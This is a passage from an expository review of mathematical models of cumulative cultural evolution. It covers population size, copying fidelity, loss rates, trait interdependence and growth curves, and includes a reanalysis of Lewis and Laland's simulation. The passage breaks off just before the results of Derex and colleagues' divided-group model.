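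Vaesen accepts this defence for losses but points out that the argument reverses for gains. Powell and colleagues were explaining a gain, so a strong preference for skilled teachers made their result easier to obtain. Population size had almost no effect, except in very small groups, when Vaesen let learners choose the second adult at random, and no effect when he made them conformists, who preferred adults with typical levels of skill.

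The finding for random choice makes sense because each learner compares only two results, one from a parent and one from another adult, however many people live nearby. In Henrich's model, a large population helps because learners choose the best of *N*. Even with Powell and colleagues' original rule, Vaesen found little benefit beyond 250 people, and a population of 1,000 could sustain skills of much the same complexity as one of 250.

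Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, reply to a later paper by Vaesen and others that repeated these objections. They cite laboratory evidence that infants, children and adults all use signs of skill or success to decide whom to learn from. They say that people in small-scale societies typically learn first from their parents and later from someone more successful, as Aka foragers in central Africa learn from great hunters. They add that other models, including some with conformist learners, also predict an effect of population size.

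Given this evidence, people are unlikely to learn purely by random or conformist copying, but it does not show that they can find the best teacher among thousands. The claim in the reply is only that some people can sometimes judge who is more successful. The size of the population effect depends on how often they can do this and how widely they can search.

Other modellers have limited how many people each learner knows. If everyone knows about thirty people, an outstanding net-maker has only about thirty potential learners, however large the population. An improvement has to pass from one circle of acquaintances to the next, and some of the skill is lost in copying each time. According to Andersson and Read, Ryan Baldini found in 2013 that the size of these personal networks and the rate of copying errors mattered far more than total population. Total population had a strong effect only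 when innovations were rare and easy to learn, because the supply of new ideas was then the main constraint.

Kobayashi and Aoki reached a similar conclusion about networks in 2012. When they also let generations overlap, their model required much smaller populations than Henrich's, probably because an expert who lives through several rounds of learning gives the population more than one chance to produce a successor.

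Henrich's definition of *N* as the pool of learners already allows for some of this. The remaining disagreement is about what kind of contact lets people learn from one another. Henrich and colleagues cite research on the Hadza of Tanzania and the Ache of Paraguay, who acquire cultural information from broad networks beyond their own bands. Andersson and Read answer that a visitor may pick up news or an idea, but a difficult craft takes long and close practice with an expert. In their view, what matters for such crafts is mainly the size of the residential group. If they are right, a society's pool of learners is much smaller for a difficult craft than for a simple trick.

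### Traits with interdependent parts

Henrich's α measures complexity as difficulty of copying. The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon instead defined it by how much a thing's parts depend on one another. A spear-maker who changes the shaft's thickness, for example, may also have to change the binding and the point. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, asked whether larger populations still have an advantage when traits are complex in Simon's sense.

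The model represents a trait as a string of elements, each of which a person can carry out in one of two ways. How well an element works depends on which way it and a set number of other elements are carried out. The trait's value is the average of how well its elements work. Learners copy each element separately, with a small chance of error. An error affects only one element if the elements are independent, but it changes how well every element works if each depends on all the others.

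Querbes and colleagues simulated populations of 10 and 500 for 100 generations, with 200 different sets of element values for each level of complexity. In one version, skilled people were more likely to attract learners, but learners did not always learn from the most skilled person. The larger population did better when the elements were fairly independent and copying was fairly accurate. With many dependencies or frequent errors, it no longer did consistently better. In some of these cases, even a population of 10,000 did not do significantly better than one of 10.

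There were two reasons: good teachers stood out less from everyone else, so learners often chose worse ones, and improvements rarely lasted. If a trait has 50 elements, each with a 1% error rate, a learner has a 39.5% chance of making at least one mistake. If the elements are tightly linked, that mistake can undo most of what earlier generations achieved.

When Querbes and colleagues let every learner find the single best teacher, the larger population regained its advantage in most cases, though not when copying errors were frequent. The effect of population size therefore depends again on how well learners choose their teachers. On one measure, the larger population lost its advantage only in extreme cases, where each of a trait's 50 elements depended on 30 or more others. People usually try to design tools so that they can change one part without ruining the rest. Querbes and colleagues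 say that the archaeological evidence cannot yet show which definition of complexity fits prehistoric technology.

### The error threshold

Their result resembles an older one from molecular evolution. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen argued that copying errors limit the length of a molecule that natural selection can preserve. If each unit copies correctly with probability *q*, a molecule of *L* units copies without error with probability *q*ᴸ. At *q* = 0.99, a molecule of 10 units copies perfectly about 90% of the time, but one of 500 units does so less than 1% of the time.

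Suppose the best sequence makes *s* copies for every one that its rivals make. It persists only if *s* × *q*ᴸ is greater than 1. This condition is like Enquist and colleagues' *pn* > 1, except that the chance of copying without error, *q*ᴸ, shrinks as the sequence gets longer. Above a certain length, called the error threshold, errors destroy the best sequence faster than selection can multiply it.

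Early life faced a circular problem known as Eigen's paradox. Long molecules need machinery that corrects copying errors, but the instructions for building that machinery are too long to survive without it. Modern cells have this machinery and copy their DNA with extremely few errors.

Claes Andersson, a researcher on complex systems, proposed in 2011 that early human culture faced a similar problem. He argued that people's ability to retain inventions may have been as important to the slow pace of technological change in the Palaeolithic as their ability to invent, which most explanations focus on. Without good ways of teaching, people could not keep complex techniques, and better ways of teaching may have been among the techniques they could not keep.

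Andersson (2013), in *Fidelity and the Emergence of Stable and Cumulative Sociotechnical Systems*, developed the idea in a simulation. A trait has *C* components, and a learner who gets any of them wrong loses the trait. The chance of success is therefore *q*ᶜ, where *q* is now the chance of learning one component correctly. Learners prefer teachers with more complex traits, on the assumption that complexity lets people do things they otherwise couldn't. Complexity then rises towards a ceiling at

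*C* = −1 / ln *q*

The formula gives a ceiling of about 9 components at *q* = 0.9, 19 at 0.95 and 99 at 0.99. If a trait attracts learners in proportion to *C*, and a share *q*ᶜ of them succeed, the number of successful learners is proportional to *C* × *q*ᶜ, which is greatest when *C* equals this ceiling. Average complexity in the simulations was about 36% of the ceiling, but it rose with *q* in the same way.

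Culture was unstable even when fidelity was high. Learners kept choosing the most complex traits, which pushed the whole population past the ceiling, where most attempts at learning failed. The number of people with a working trait then shrank until, by chance, nobody had one. A higher *q* raised the ceiling but did not prevent these crashes, and a stronger preference for complexity made them more frequent.

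Andersson's model avoided crashes when some failed attempts produced a simpler version of the trait that still worked. In a population of 100, it was enough for this to happen in 5% of failures, but groups of ten needed such partial successes much more often. Apprenticeship may allow them, because an apprentice who never masters the whole craft can still practise and teach the easier parts. Beyond very small groups, population size had little effect on how complex traits became, but larger populations went longer between crashes.

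*Fidelity and the Speed of the Treadmill* (Andersson and Törnberg, 2016) combines this model with Henrich's, which is often called the treadmill model because people must keep improving a skill just to offset copying losses. In the combined model, copying errors grow with the complexity of the trait, the strength of learners' preference for skilled teachers can vary, and learners' results follow a normal distribution.

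Group size mattered only in small groups, and Andersson and Read put the boundary at about 15 people. In one simulation, Andersson and Törnberg cut the population in stages from 5,120 to 20, and average complexity fell only from about 21 to about 17. Under Henrich's formula, the same cut would lower the highest sustainable α by 61%. Population size had little effect on average complexity unless learners strongly preferred skilled teachers, and at one intermediate strength of preference, larger groups did slightly worse.

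The two models differ so much because Henrich keeps the difficulty of copying fixed while skill improves. In the combined model, every gain in complexity makes the trait harder to pass on, and extra learners soon cannot make up for the additional errors. Fidelity had a much stronger effect than the number of learners. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.975 increased complexity so much that the population had barely settled at its new level after 100 generations. The exact figures are less certain, because Andersson and Törnberg had no data on how copying ability varies between people and assumed it follows the distribution of IQ scores.

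## How loss, invention, modification and combination interact

The models of Henrich and Andersson cover one skill or trait at a time, so they cannot show what happens when people combine old traits into new ones. Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, simulated a stock of traits and compared the effects of losing a trait, inventing one from nothing, modifying one and combining two. They were testing an argument that Enquist and colleagues had made only in words, that longer-lasting traits give people more chances to improve and combine them.

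### The simulation

The population starts with two traits, drawn at random from ten possible seed traits, which people can invent without any earlier trait. The program then runs through 5,000 events. Each event is one of the following:

- an invention, with probability *r*₁, which adds a seed trait
- a combination, with probability *r*₂, which joins two existing traits into a new one
- a modification, with probability *r*₃, which adds a new variant of an existing trait
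- a loss, with probability *r*₄, which removes one trait.

The simulation builds on a framework that Enquist, Ghirlanda and Eriksson published in 2011. In the main analysis, the probabilities of loss, invention, modification and combination add up to 1. A trait stays in the stock after someone modifies or combines it, so it can have many descendants.

In the model, people cannot combine two composite traits that share a seed. Suppose cord, stave and hook are seeds. People can join cord and stave into a bow, and cord and hook into a fishing line, but they cannot combine the bow with the line, because both contain cord. A trait can therefore contain at most ten seeds, and there are only 1,023 possible sets of seeds. There is no limit on how much people can modify a trait, and Lewis and Laland call all the traits built from the same set of seeds a lineage, however much they have been modified.

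Each trait also has a utility, a number that measures how useful it is. Seeds start with a utility between 0.75 and 1. A modified trait has the utility of the original plus a random amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. A combined trait has the utility of the better of its two parts plus a random amount of the same kind.

A modification is as likely to make a trait worse as better. The population's set of traits improves mainly because useful traits last longer. When a loss occurs, each trait's chance of being lost is inversely proportional to its utility. If a population has two traits of utility 1 and one of utility 0.5, the poorer trait has a 50% chance of being lost and each of the others has a 25% chance. Lewis and Laland justify this rule with evidence that people and other animals prefer to copy successful individuals.

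### What the simulations found

Lewis and Laland varied the loss rate from 0.2 to 0.7 and the other three rates from 0.1 upwards, in steps of 0.1. They ran each of the 56 resulting settings ten times. For every run they averaged the number of traits and lineages, their complexity and their utility over the last 1,000 events. A trait's complexity is the number of seeds it contains plus the number of modifications.

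They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of a set of measures that captures as much of their variation as possible. The resulting composite measure of cumulative culture captured 67.3% of the variation. A population with a high score has more traits and lineages, more complex traits and a higher average utility, though its least useful traits tend to have lower utility.

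The loss rate alone explained 75% of the variance in this composite measure. Combination explained 30% and modification 10%, while invention had no significant effect. These figures sum to more than 100% because the four rates are linked, so each partly predicts the others.

Culture accumulated only when the loss rate was 0.5 or lower. Above 0.5, some populations went through periods with no traits. At 0.5, populations accumulated a little culture, and when the loss rate fell from 0.5 to 0.4, the number of traits, their complexity and their utility all jumped. Lewis and Laland conclude that there may be a minimum level of transmission fidelity below which culture cannot accumulate.

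### What the threshold means

Simple counting explains most of this threshold. Each event adds or removes one trait, so while there are still seeds to invent, the expected change in the number of traits per event is

(*r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃) − *r*₄ = 1 − 2*r*₄

This is positive only if *r*₄ is below 0.5. A threshold near 0.5 would therefore appear regardless of what the traits were or how people learned them.

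Inventions cannot keep the stock growing for long, because there are only ten seeds. Once the population has them all, an invention can add nothing until a seed disappears. From then on, lasting growth requires

*r*₂ + *r*₃ > *r*₄

Lewis and Laland plot two cases that can be used to check this condition, both with a loss rate of 0.4. In the first, *r*₁ was 0.3, *r*₂ was 0.1 and *r*₃ was 0.2. Combination and modification together came to 0.3, less than the loss rate, and the number of traits levelled off below about 80. In the second, *r*₁ was 0.1, *r*₂ was 0.2 and *r*₃ was 0.3. Combination and modification came to 0.5, and the number of traits kept growing into the hundreds. By this count, the second case should reach about 500 traits after 5,000 events, since it gains 0.1 of a trait per event on average. In the first case, inventions had to make up a shortfall of 0.1 per event, so about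 a third of them replaced seeds that the population had lost.

The same condition explains the jump between 0.5 and 0.4. The table shows how many of the 56 settings satisfy it at each loss rate.

| Loss rate | Settings | Settings that allow lasting growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 21 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 15 | 12 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0 |

At a loss rate of 0.5, invention takes up at least 0.1 of the remaining 0.5, so combination and modification together can never exceed 0.4. At a loss rate of 0.4, growth can last in four of the ten settings, and at a loss rate of 0.2, it can last in all but one setting. This agrees with Lewis and Laland's observation that culture seemed almost bound to accumulate at low loss rates.

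Traits that share a seed cannot be combined, and the count assumes that a permitted pair is always available. If sometimes there is none, growth requires slightly more modification or slightly less loss.

Counting also explains much of the ranking of the four processes. The 56 settings vary all four rates to the same extent, so we can calculate how much of the variation in *r*₂ + *r*₃ − *r*₄ each rate would explain by itself. The table compares these shares with those Lewis and Laland found for their composite measure.

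| Process | Share of variance in the composite measure | Share of variance in *r*₂ + *r*₃ − *r*₄ |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 75% | 76% |
| Combination | 30% | 27% |
| Modification | 10% | 27% |
| Invention | not significant | 3% |

The match for loss is probably closer than we should expect, because the composite measure does not rise in proportion to this sum. Still, loss would have ranked far above the other processes in almost any simulation with these rules and settings. The count gives modification too much weight, probably because several parts of the composite measure count only seeds or lineages, which modification does not create. A composite with fewer such parts would have put modification closer to combination.

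Lewis and Laland also report that the number of traits grew exponentially in some cases. In their model, the number of traits grows linearly, on average, with the number of events. Growth becomes exponential when they convert events into time, because they assume that the number of events per unit of time is proportional to the number of traits. This assumption is reasonable, since having more traits means there are more to build on and more to lose.

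### Separating loss from creativity

In the main analysis, *r*₄ is the share of all events that are losses, so it falls if people lose fewer traits or create more. A society that loses six traits and gains four in a century has a loss rate of 0.6. If it halves its losses, three of its seven events are losses and the rate is 0.43. If it instead doubles its gains, six of its fourteen events are losses and the rate is also 0.43. The total rate of creation is 1 − *r*₄, so it would explain the same 75% of the variance as the loss rate.

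Lewis and Laland anticipated this objection and ran a second set of simulations in which they varied the four rates independently. Loss still mattered most. The four strongest effects on cumulative culture were the loss rate itself and interactions that involved it, meaning that the effect of another process depended on the loss rate.

This reply is partly convincing. If the rates vary independently over equal ranges, the growth condition gives loss, combination and modification the same importance, so the constraint cannot explain why loss still mattered most. Loss may matter more because a trait that disappears takes its possible descendants with it. A population that loses all its traits has to start again from seeds, while one that stops combining traits keeps those it has. But the ranking also depends on how widely each rate varies, and the second set of simulations covered the possible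 values more coarsely because it took more computing time.

The ranking of the creative processes also changed in the independent runs, where modification had a larger effect than combination and the interaction between the two had a larger effect than either alone. Lewis and Laland mention this as a caution, but they conclude in their abstract that progress depends more on combination than on modification. Their evidence supports the weaker claim that the two processes work best together. Even in the main analysis, the most complex traits appeared when both rates were intermediate, because complexity requires both joining seeds and refining the result.

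The finding about invention depends heavily on the simulation's rules. Inventions can only supply simple seeds, which soon run out. Doubling the number of seeds to 20 gave similar results, as one would expect, since 20 seeds also run out within 5,000 events. The rules prevent one person from creating a complex and highly useful trait from scratch. Lewis and Laland defend this restriction by citing historians of technology who reject the "myth of the heroic inventor", but because the simulation assumes the restriction, it is not further evidence against that myth.

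### How modification protects against loss

At intermediate loss rates, populations that modified their traits more often had more lineages, even though a modification never starts a lineage. Populations that invented more often had fewer, even though inventions introduce new seeds. Lewis and Laland attribute both results to the number of variants in a lineage. A village that knows five kinds of bow stops making bows only if it loses all five, whereas a village that knows one kind can stop after a single loss. Additional variants protect a lineage much as additional holders protect a trait in the model of Enquist and colleagues. Because the rates add up to 1, more invention meant less modification, and so fewer variants to protect each lineage.

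This protection depends on the variants disappearing one at a time. In a real village, two old bow-makers may be the only people who know how to make any of the five kinds, and an epidemic that killed them both would end the whole lineage at once. The model does not include people, so it cannot represent that risk.

It also depends on the old version surviving after someone improves it. New versions often replace old ones, as when everyone in a village gives up a weaker knot for a stronger one. If every new version replaced the old one, modification would not increase the number of traits, and lasting growth would require *r*₂ alone to exceed *r*₄. The growing case described above would then stall, because its combination rate (0.2) was lower than its loss rate (0.4). Culture could still improve as individual traits got better.

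Learners who modify and combine traits as they copy them keep abandoning the less useful ones. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith suggested that too much of this could prevent lineages from building up. Lewis and Laland partly agree, but in their model this happens only at very high loss rates.

Rare loss can also be a disadvantage, because loss is the only process in Lewis and Laland's model that removes bad traits. When modification was frequent and loss rare, populations built up many variants, including some with very low utility, and never settled on a best way of doing anything. Lewis and Laland attribute this to the lack of loss and suggest that it may help to explain why harmful customs persist in human societies.

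### Loss rate as a stand-in for fidelity

The simulation does not include copying or fidelity. Lewis and Laland use the loss rate as a substitute for fidelity, reasoning that traits last longer when people copy them more accurately. The simulation therefore supports only part of their main conclusion about fidelity, that less loss leads to more accumulation. The other part, that better copying leads to less loss, comes from the model of Enquist and colleagues.

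Better copying reduces loss in that model, but so does having more learners and cultural parents. Lewis and Laland say their results support the idea that large populations help knowledge to accumulate, because traits disappear less often in them. The same simulation could therefore also support the claim that population size is the key.

The simulation also doesn't show how accurate copying has to be. The probability of learning a trait that corresponds to a loss rate of 0.5 would depend on the number of learners, how many people each of them copies and how often people create new traits. As Lewis and Laland argue, a small improvement in copying could carry a population across the threshold, because a trait's expected lifetime rises steeply with fidelity. This would happen only if the population was already close to the threshold.

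Kempe, Lycett and Mesoudi, in *From cultural traditions to cumulative culture*, point out that models of this kind cannot be used to study population size or migration. Their own model has individual learners and an explicit copying accuracy, *a*. A trait has an unlimited number of levels, and a person must master each level before learning the next. A newcomer visits *n* randomly chosen people in turn and tries to learn more levels from each, succeeding at each new level with probability *a*. The chance of learning seven levels from a single expert is *a*⁷, or about 48% if *a* is 0.9 and 21% if it is 0.8. After these visits, the newcomer has a probability *μ* of adding one more level without help.

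The average level rose linearly with the number of people each learner visited, and also rose with copying accuracy. Raising *μ* from 0.1 to 1 added only about three levels, whatever the other values were. Kempe and colleagues conclude, in agreement with Lewis and Laland, that innovation matters far less than accurate copying. But three levels is not obviously a small gain, since they compare the levels in their model with the number of parts in fishing tools from Oceania, which averages between three and seven. They also use "innovation" to mean a one-step improvement to an existing trait, so their result concerns modification rather than the invention of seeds.

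Their model also shows that the level of a culture is a poor guide to its fidelity, because many combinations of copying accuracy (*a*) and number of people copied (*n*) produce the same average level. Learners who copy badly can compensate by copying more people. When Kempe and colleagues combined this model with one of many separate traits, populations ended up with either a few simple traits or many complex ones. They attribute the difference to the combined effect of *a* and *n*.

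*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, another simulation, gives fidelity a larger role. It models the joint evolution of brain size, knowledge and social learning, and treats fidelity as a separate quantity. Large brains and social learning evolved under a wide range of conditions once fidelity exceeded 0.85 in populations that already relied on social learning, but fidelity had to be nearly perfect in populations that began by learning almost everything alone. These thresholds may be too high, because the modellers deliberately made conditions unfavourable to social learning. The thresholds also cannot be compared with a loss rate of 0.5, because they concern whether a species will evolve to depend on learning from others.

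### Whether other animals can modify what they learn

Lewis and Laland argue that other species lack cumulative culture because they copy inaccurately. Laland repeated the argument in a 2017 book, with a chart that places humans above other species on a scale of fidelity. Charbonneau objects that no measurements support this ranking. Lewis and Laland had acknowledged in 2012 that nobody had data on the typical fidelity of different species or of different ways of learning.

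Their simulation leaves another explanation untested, because they never set the rate of combination or modification to zero. They wanted to study how the processes interact, not how a species first acquires them. A population that could neither combine nor modify traits would never have more than ten, even if it lost none. *All Innovations are Equal, but Some More than Others* (Charbonneau, 2015) argues that other animals may lack cumulative culture for a similar reason. Researchers have found that many species are inventive, and some have inferred that animals must lack accurate copying. But most of the recorded cases are innovations from scratch, such as when a chimpanzee playing with stones discovers how to crack nuts. A species twice as inventive as humans in this sense would still have no cumulative culture if its members never altered what they learned from one another.

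Charbonneau describes a technique as a recipe in which actions serve intermediate goals. Some modifications alter a single action, such as the angle at which one stone strikes another. Others, such as fixing a stone point to a spear with adhesive, rearrange the goals and require many actions to change too. Great apes seem able to learn recipes with several layers of goals, but there is little sign that they deliberately rearrange those goals. If the next workable technique differs from the present one in many actions, a population that can change only one action at a time may never reach it, however faithfully it copies. Lewis and Laland's model leaves out this obstacle, because every modification in it produces a variant about as useful as the original.

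The two explanations overlap, since an animal can pass on a modification only if others copy the part that changed. A chimpanzee that steadies its wooden anvil with extra stones has improved its technique, but if the others learn from watching it only that nuts can be opened, the improvement is lost when the inventor dies. Poor copying would then prevent modification as well as cause loss, so *r*₃ and *r*₄ would not vary independently in real species. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to find a species that modifies its traditions but still fails to accumulate improvements. In 2015, Charbonneau knew of no study that had found one.

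## How dependence between inventions shapes growth

Whether a culture levels off, grows steadily or grows exponentially depends on how quickly gains and losses rise with the number of traits. Lewis and Laland assumed that both rise in proportion to that number, so culture grew exponentially in some of their populations. Other modellers have made different assumptions and found different growth curves.

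Real data also show several patterns of growth. *Modelling cultural evolution* (Jansson, 2026) gives examples of growth that accelerates, such as scientific publications and the number of transistors on a chip, and of growth that levels off, such as mobile phone subscriptions. Subscriptions measure how many people have one trait, so they must level off once nearly everybody has it, whereas the number of different traits has no such obvious limit.

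### Creativity that rises with culture

*Why does human culture increase exponentially?* (Enquist, Ghirlanda and colleagues, 2008) begins with historical records in which the number of poems, musical works and scientific discoveries grows exponentially. It models how people's abilities to create culture and pass it on could produce such growth.

Suppose people create *a* new traits per generation, regardless of what they already know, and lose a fraction *λ* of their existing traits. The stock then changes as follows:

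*K*ₜ₊₁ = *K*ₜ + *a* − *λK*ₜ

The stock of traits stops growing when losses equal gains, at *K* = *a*/*λ*. If people create ten traits per generation (*a* = 10) and lose 10% of their stock (*λ* = 0.1), the ceiling is 100 traits, because they then lose ten per generation. Better copying lowers *λ* and raises the ceiling. But even if people lost nothing, they would add only ten traits per generation, so growth would be linear. Enquist and colleagues conclude that transmission alone cannot make culture grow exponentially.

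Exponential growth, they argue, requires creativity that increases with culture. If each existing trait leads to an average of *c* further traits per generation, the equation becomes

*K*ₜ₊₁ = *K*ₜ + *a* + *cK*ₜ − *λK*ₜ

The stock grows exponentially if *c* is greater than *λ*, and at a constant rate if the two are equal. If *c* is smaller, the stock still levels off, at *a*/(*λ* − *c*). The table shows the number of traits in a population that starts with none, when *a* is 10.

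| Assumptions | After 10 generations | After 20 | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *c* = 0, 10% loss | 65 | 88 | 99 | 100 |
| *c* = 0, no loss | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
| *c* = 0.08, 10% loss | 91 | 166 | 318 | 434 |
| *c* = 0.15, 10% loss | 126 | 331 | 2,093 | 26,100 |

With a *c* of 0.08, culture makes people more creative, but not enough to keep gains ahead of losses, and the stock eventually levels off at 500. An observer who saw only the first 20 generations could easily mistake this for steady growth.

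In *Phase synchronization between culture and climate forcing* (2024), climate researchers model culture in early hunter populations. Culture gains random innovations in proportion to population density and loses a fixed fraction of its stock. At constant density, it fluctuates around a ceiling, and doubling the density doubles the ceiling.

An exponential curve in a historical record is not enough to show that culture has made people more creative. If the number of poets grows exponentially, so will the number of poems, even if each poet writes no more than before. Loss can also make output appear to grow. Suppose poets write ten poems in total each generation, and 10% of the surviving poems disappear each generation. On average, 3.5 of the ten poems written ten generations ago will have survived, and 1.2 of the ten written twenty generations ago. The number of surviving poems from each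 generation would rise exponentially towards the present, even though output had stayed constant.

Many researchers regard the ability to copy as the main genetic obstacle to the origin of human culture, since natural selection cannot favour copying when there is nothing to copy. Enquist and colleagues suggest that individual creativity increased first, which gave people enough worth copying. Lewis and Laland put more weight on fidelity, but the two positions are compatible, because the condition for exponential growth, *c* > *λ*, and the condition for lasting growth in Lewis and Laland's simulation both involve creation and loss.

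### Five kinds of dependence

The value of *c* summarises many ways in which one trait can lead to another. Enquist, Ghirlanda and Eriksson (2011) separated these in a framework where traits appear and disappear at random, with probabilities that depend on the traits already present. They explored independent traits, stepwise modification, differentiation, combination and systems of traits. *Cultural adaptation is maximised when intelligent individuals rarely think for themselves* (Miu and Morgan, 2020) reports that these assumptions led to different rates of growth and patterns of diversity.

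Independent traits follow the first equation above, so the stock has a ceiling.

In stepwise modification, each version can come only from the version before it, as with successive designs of a plough. Only the newest version can be improved, however long the series gets, so improvements arrive at a constant rate. If people can lose only the newest version, the rate of loss is constant too. The series then lengthens steadily if improvements are more frequent than losses, and otherwise keeps falling back towards its start.

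Differentiation means that one trait can have several offshoots, each of which can branch again. A general-purpose knife might lead to separate knives for skinning, carving and cutting reeds. Because any trait can branch, the rate at which new traits appear rises in proportion to the number that already exist. Growth is exponential if new offshoots outnumber losses.

Combination can make growth faster still, because the number of pairs rises faster than the number of traits. Ten traits form 45 pairs, twenty form 190 and a hundred form 4,950. Suppose each pair has a one-in-a-thousand chance per generation of yielding a new trait, while each trait has a 10% chance of disappearing. The number of traits then falls if the population has fewer than 201 and grows faster than exponentially if it has more. Such growth cannot last in practice, because people have limited time to test combinations and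 most combinations are useless.

When cultural traits form a system, they make one another more or less likely to appear or survive. Roads make cars more useful, for example, while a rule to drive on the left excludes a rule to drive on the right. *Epistasis between cultural traits causes paradigm shifts in cultural evolution* models a culture that has to stay coherent while its environment slowly changes. In the model, the culture changes abruptly only if its traits interact.

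These rules also affect how groups come to differ. Two groups that work through the same series of improvements can differ only in how far they have progressed, so the more advanced group knows everything the other does. When traits branch or combine, each group may know things that the other does not, and both can gain from contact.

Dependence can also exist between the steps of a single technique. Miu and Morgan give the example of cassava, a root that contains cyanide and needs several days of fermenting, drying and cooking. They simulated techniques with ten steps, where the benefit of each step depended on the choices made at the two before it. When the steps were nearly independent, it made little difference whether learners refined what they had inherited or recombined steps from several people. With strong dependence, populations did best if their members were highly intelligent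 but rarely innovated and mostly recombined existing solutions.

### Rare leaps and bursts of invention

Some archaeologists describe prehistoric technology as growing gradually at an increasing rate, while others describe long periods without change followed by sudden shifts. *Evolution in leaps* (Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman, 2015) presents a model that can produce either pattern. In the model, a population of fixed size accumulates tools. The rarest inventions, called lucky leaps, do not depend on any earlier tool.

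The first fishing net might be a leap. It creates a use for related tools, such as weights to sink it, and people may apply the same principle to nets for catching animals on land. Each leap makes between 1 and 20 related tools possible, and people usually find these at least ten times the rate of leaps. They can also combine the new tool with existing ones, but they keep only useful combinations.

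Leaps occur at a constant average rate, so if people made only leaps and lost nothing, the number of tools would grow steadily, one at a time. When leaps also lead to related tools, average growth is still linear but uneven. The population waits for a leap, then invents the tools related to it, which averaged 10.5 per leap in one set of runs.

Combining tools changes how the stock of tools grows. In one version of the model, leap tools can pair only with one another, so ten leap tools allow 45 pairs, and the stock grows roughly with the square of the number of leaps. In the other version, a new leap tool can also join any existing combination, so ten leap tools allow 1,023 tools, including the original ten, and each further leap roughly doubles the total. Even if only a fifth of combinations are useful, growth is exponential, because each leap increases the stock by about a fifth.

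The bursts depend on the difference in speed between leaps and the inventions that follow them. If people find related tools and combinations almost as slowly as they make leaps, the curve is smoother and can be nearly straight. Kolodny and colleagues also tried a version in which some combinations opened up new clusters of tools, as leaps do. Growth could then be faster than exponential, and sometimes changed from bursts to a smooth curve as the stock of tools grew.

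In *Game-Changing Innovations* (2016), the same three researchers consider inventions that change the conditions of cultural evolution, for instance by allowing a larger population. They argue that such inventions can cause sudden cultural change, so a sudden change is not good evidence that the people changed biologically. They also warn that gradual change can look sudden when much of the record is missing.

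Bursts are not good evidence of dependence between traits either. In the model from *A cultural evolutionary theory that explains both gradual and punctuated change*, they arise when people have a strong enough preference for copying what is already popular. Jansson notes that, in general, a model that reproduces a pattern shows that its assumptions are sufficient to produce it, but other assumptions may be sufficient too.

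### Losing an enabling trait

In Lewis and Laland's simulation, a loss removed one trait and left its descendants in place. Kolodny and colleagues assume that losing a leap tool also removes its related tools and combinations. If people forget how to make nets, they have no use for net weights. Most losses in their simulations were small, but occasionally a whole cluster of tools vanished at once. People soon reinvented a lost net weight because they still had nets to sink, but recovering a lost net took longer because it required another leap.

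Suppose a population gains 0.3 traits per generation on average, and each trait has a 1% chance per generation of being forgotten. If the traits are independent, the stock averages 30. If each trait depends on the one before it, so that losing one removes all the later ones, the stock averages about six. People forget any given trait no more often than before, but each loss can now remove several traits.

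The damage also depends on which traits need which others. In the main version of the model, a combination disappears only if people lose its most recent leap tool. Suppose ten leap tools have produced all 1,023 possible tools. Losing the oldest leap tool removes only that tool, while losing the newest removes 512. If a combination needs all its parts, losing any of the ten removes 512. Consistent with this, Kolodny and colleagues found that later losses were larger in their main version but not when combinations depended on all their parts. Requiring all the parts seems more realistic, since a bow needs its cord and its stave regardless of which came first.

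Some inventions need an earlier one only to be discovered, while others also need it to be used. Mesoudi's *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* (2011) gives two examples of inventions that needed earlier ones: James Watt's steam engine, which modified Thomas Newcomen's, and algebra, which needed a number system. Engineers could still build Watt's engine if they forgot Newcomen's design, but nobody can do algebra without numbers. Losing a trait therefore causes the loss of a later one only if the later trait still needs it. Models overestimate how far losses spread if they remove every descendant of a lost trait, and underestimate it if they remove none.

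In the model of Kolodny and colleagues, a tool's chance of being lost is inversely proportional to the number of people who know it. A larger population makes more leaps and also keeps each tool for longer. If leaps are the only source of new tools, doubling the population doubles the gains and halves the chance of losing each tool, so the ceiling becomes four times as high. This effect is much stronger than in Henrich's model, and it relies on everybody knowing every tool.

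The advantage shrinks if knowledge is concentrated in a few people, such as healers who know the medicinal plants. In a simulated population of 100, ten people knew all the tools and the other 90 knew half of them. This population kept about as many tools as a population of fewer than 75 people who all knew every tool.

A change of environment can make many tools useless at once. When such changes were rare, about one in 10,000 time steps, simulated populations accumulated specialised tools and then lost a large part of them. When changes happened about once every 100 steps, populations mostly accumulated tools that worked in both environments, and each change did less damage. Having many people who know a tool does little to protect it if they all stop needing it. Kolodny and colleagues suggest that environmental change is the more likely cause if large losses occur in populations of every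 size, and that chance is more likely if the losses are strongly tied to population size.

Traits may also disappear together because the same people know them. *Evolving genealogies in cultural evolution* (Wakano, Ohtsuki and colleagues, 2025) models a population in which people invent independent traits and every newborn starts with none. Whenever one person learns from another, they acquire everything the other knows. Wakano and colleagues traced back who had learned from whom. The longer these lines of learning are in total, the more inventions they contain.

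The total length of the lines rose steadily but collapsed almost to zero at random times. A run of deaths can remove the last people with the older knowledge before they teach anyone, much as an infection can die out by chance. All of that knowledge then disappears at once, even though no trait depended on another. Wakano and colleagues acknowledge that the all-or-nothing copying is unrealistic, but apprentices do learn many skills from the same master.

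### Why partly separate groups can accumulate more

If new traits come from combining old ones, a population needs a variety of traits as well as many learners. *Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018) examines the conflict between these needs with a model that represents technology as a branching tree. A person starts with one of two simple items and can improve each item in two ways, so the first level has two possible items, the second has four and the third has eight.

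People improve only the most complex item they know, and they copy the best items in their group. Complex items are harder to copy because each level adds a 20% chance of falling one level short. A learner therefore copies a level-ten item perfectly about 11% of the time. If 600 people try, about 64 should succeed, but only about one in a group of ten.

To improve an item at level *C*, a person must know at least *C*ʳ different items. If *r* is 1, following a single branch is enough, because someone who has reached level five already knows five items. If *r* is 1.6, the same person needs 13 items, most of them from other branches.

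Derex and colleagues divided 600 people into 1, 5, 10 or 60 equal groups. In each time step, people had a 1% chance of visiting another group, where they could learn and be copied before returning home. The most successful arrangement depended on *r*:

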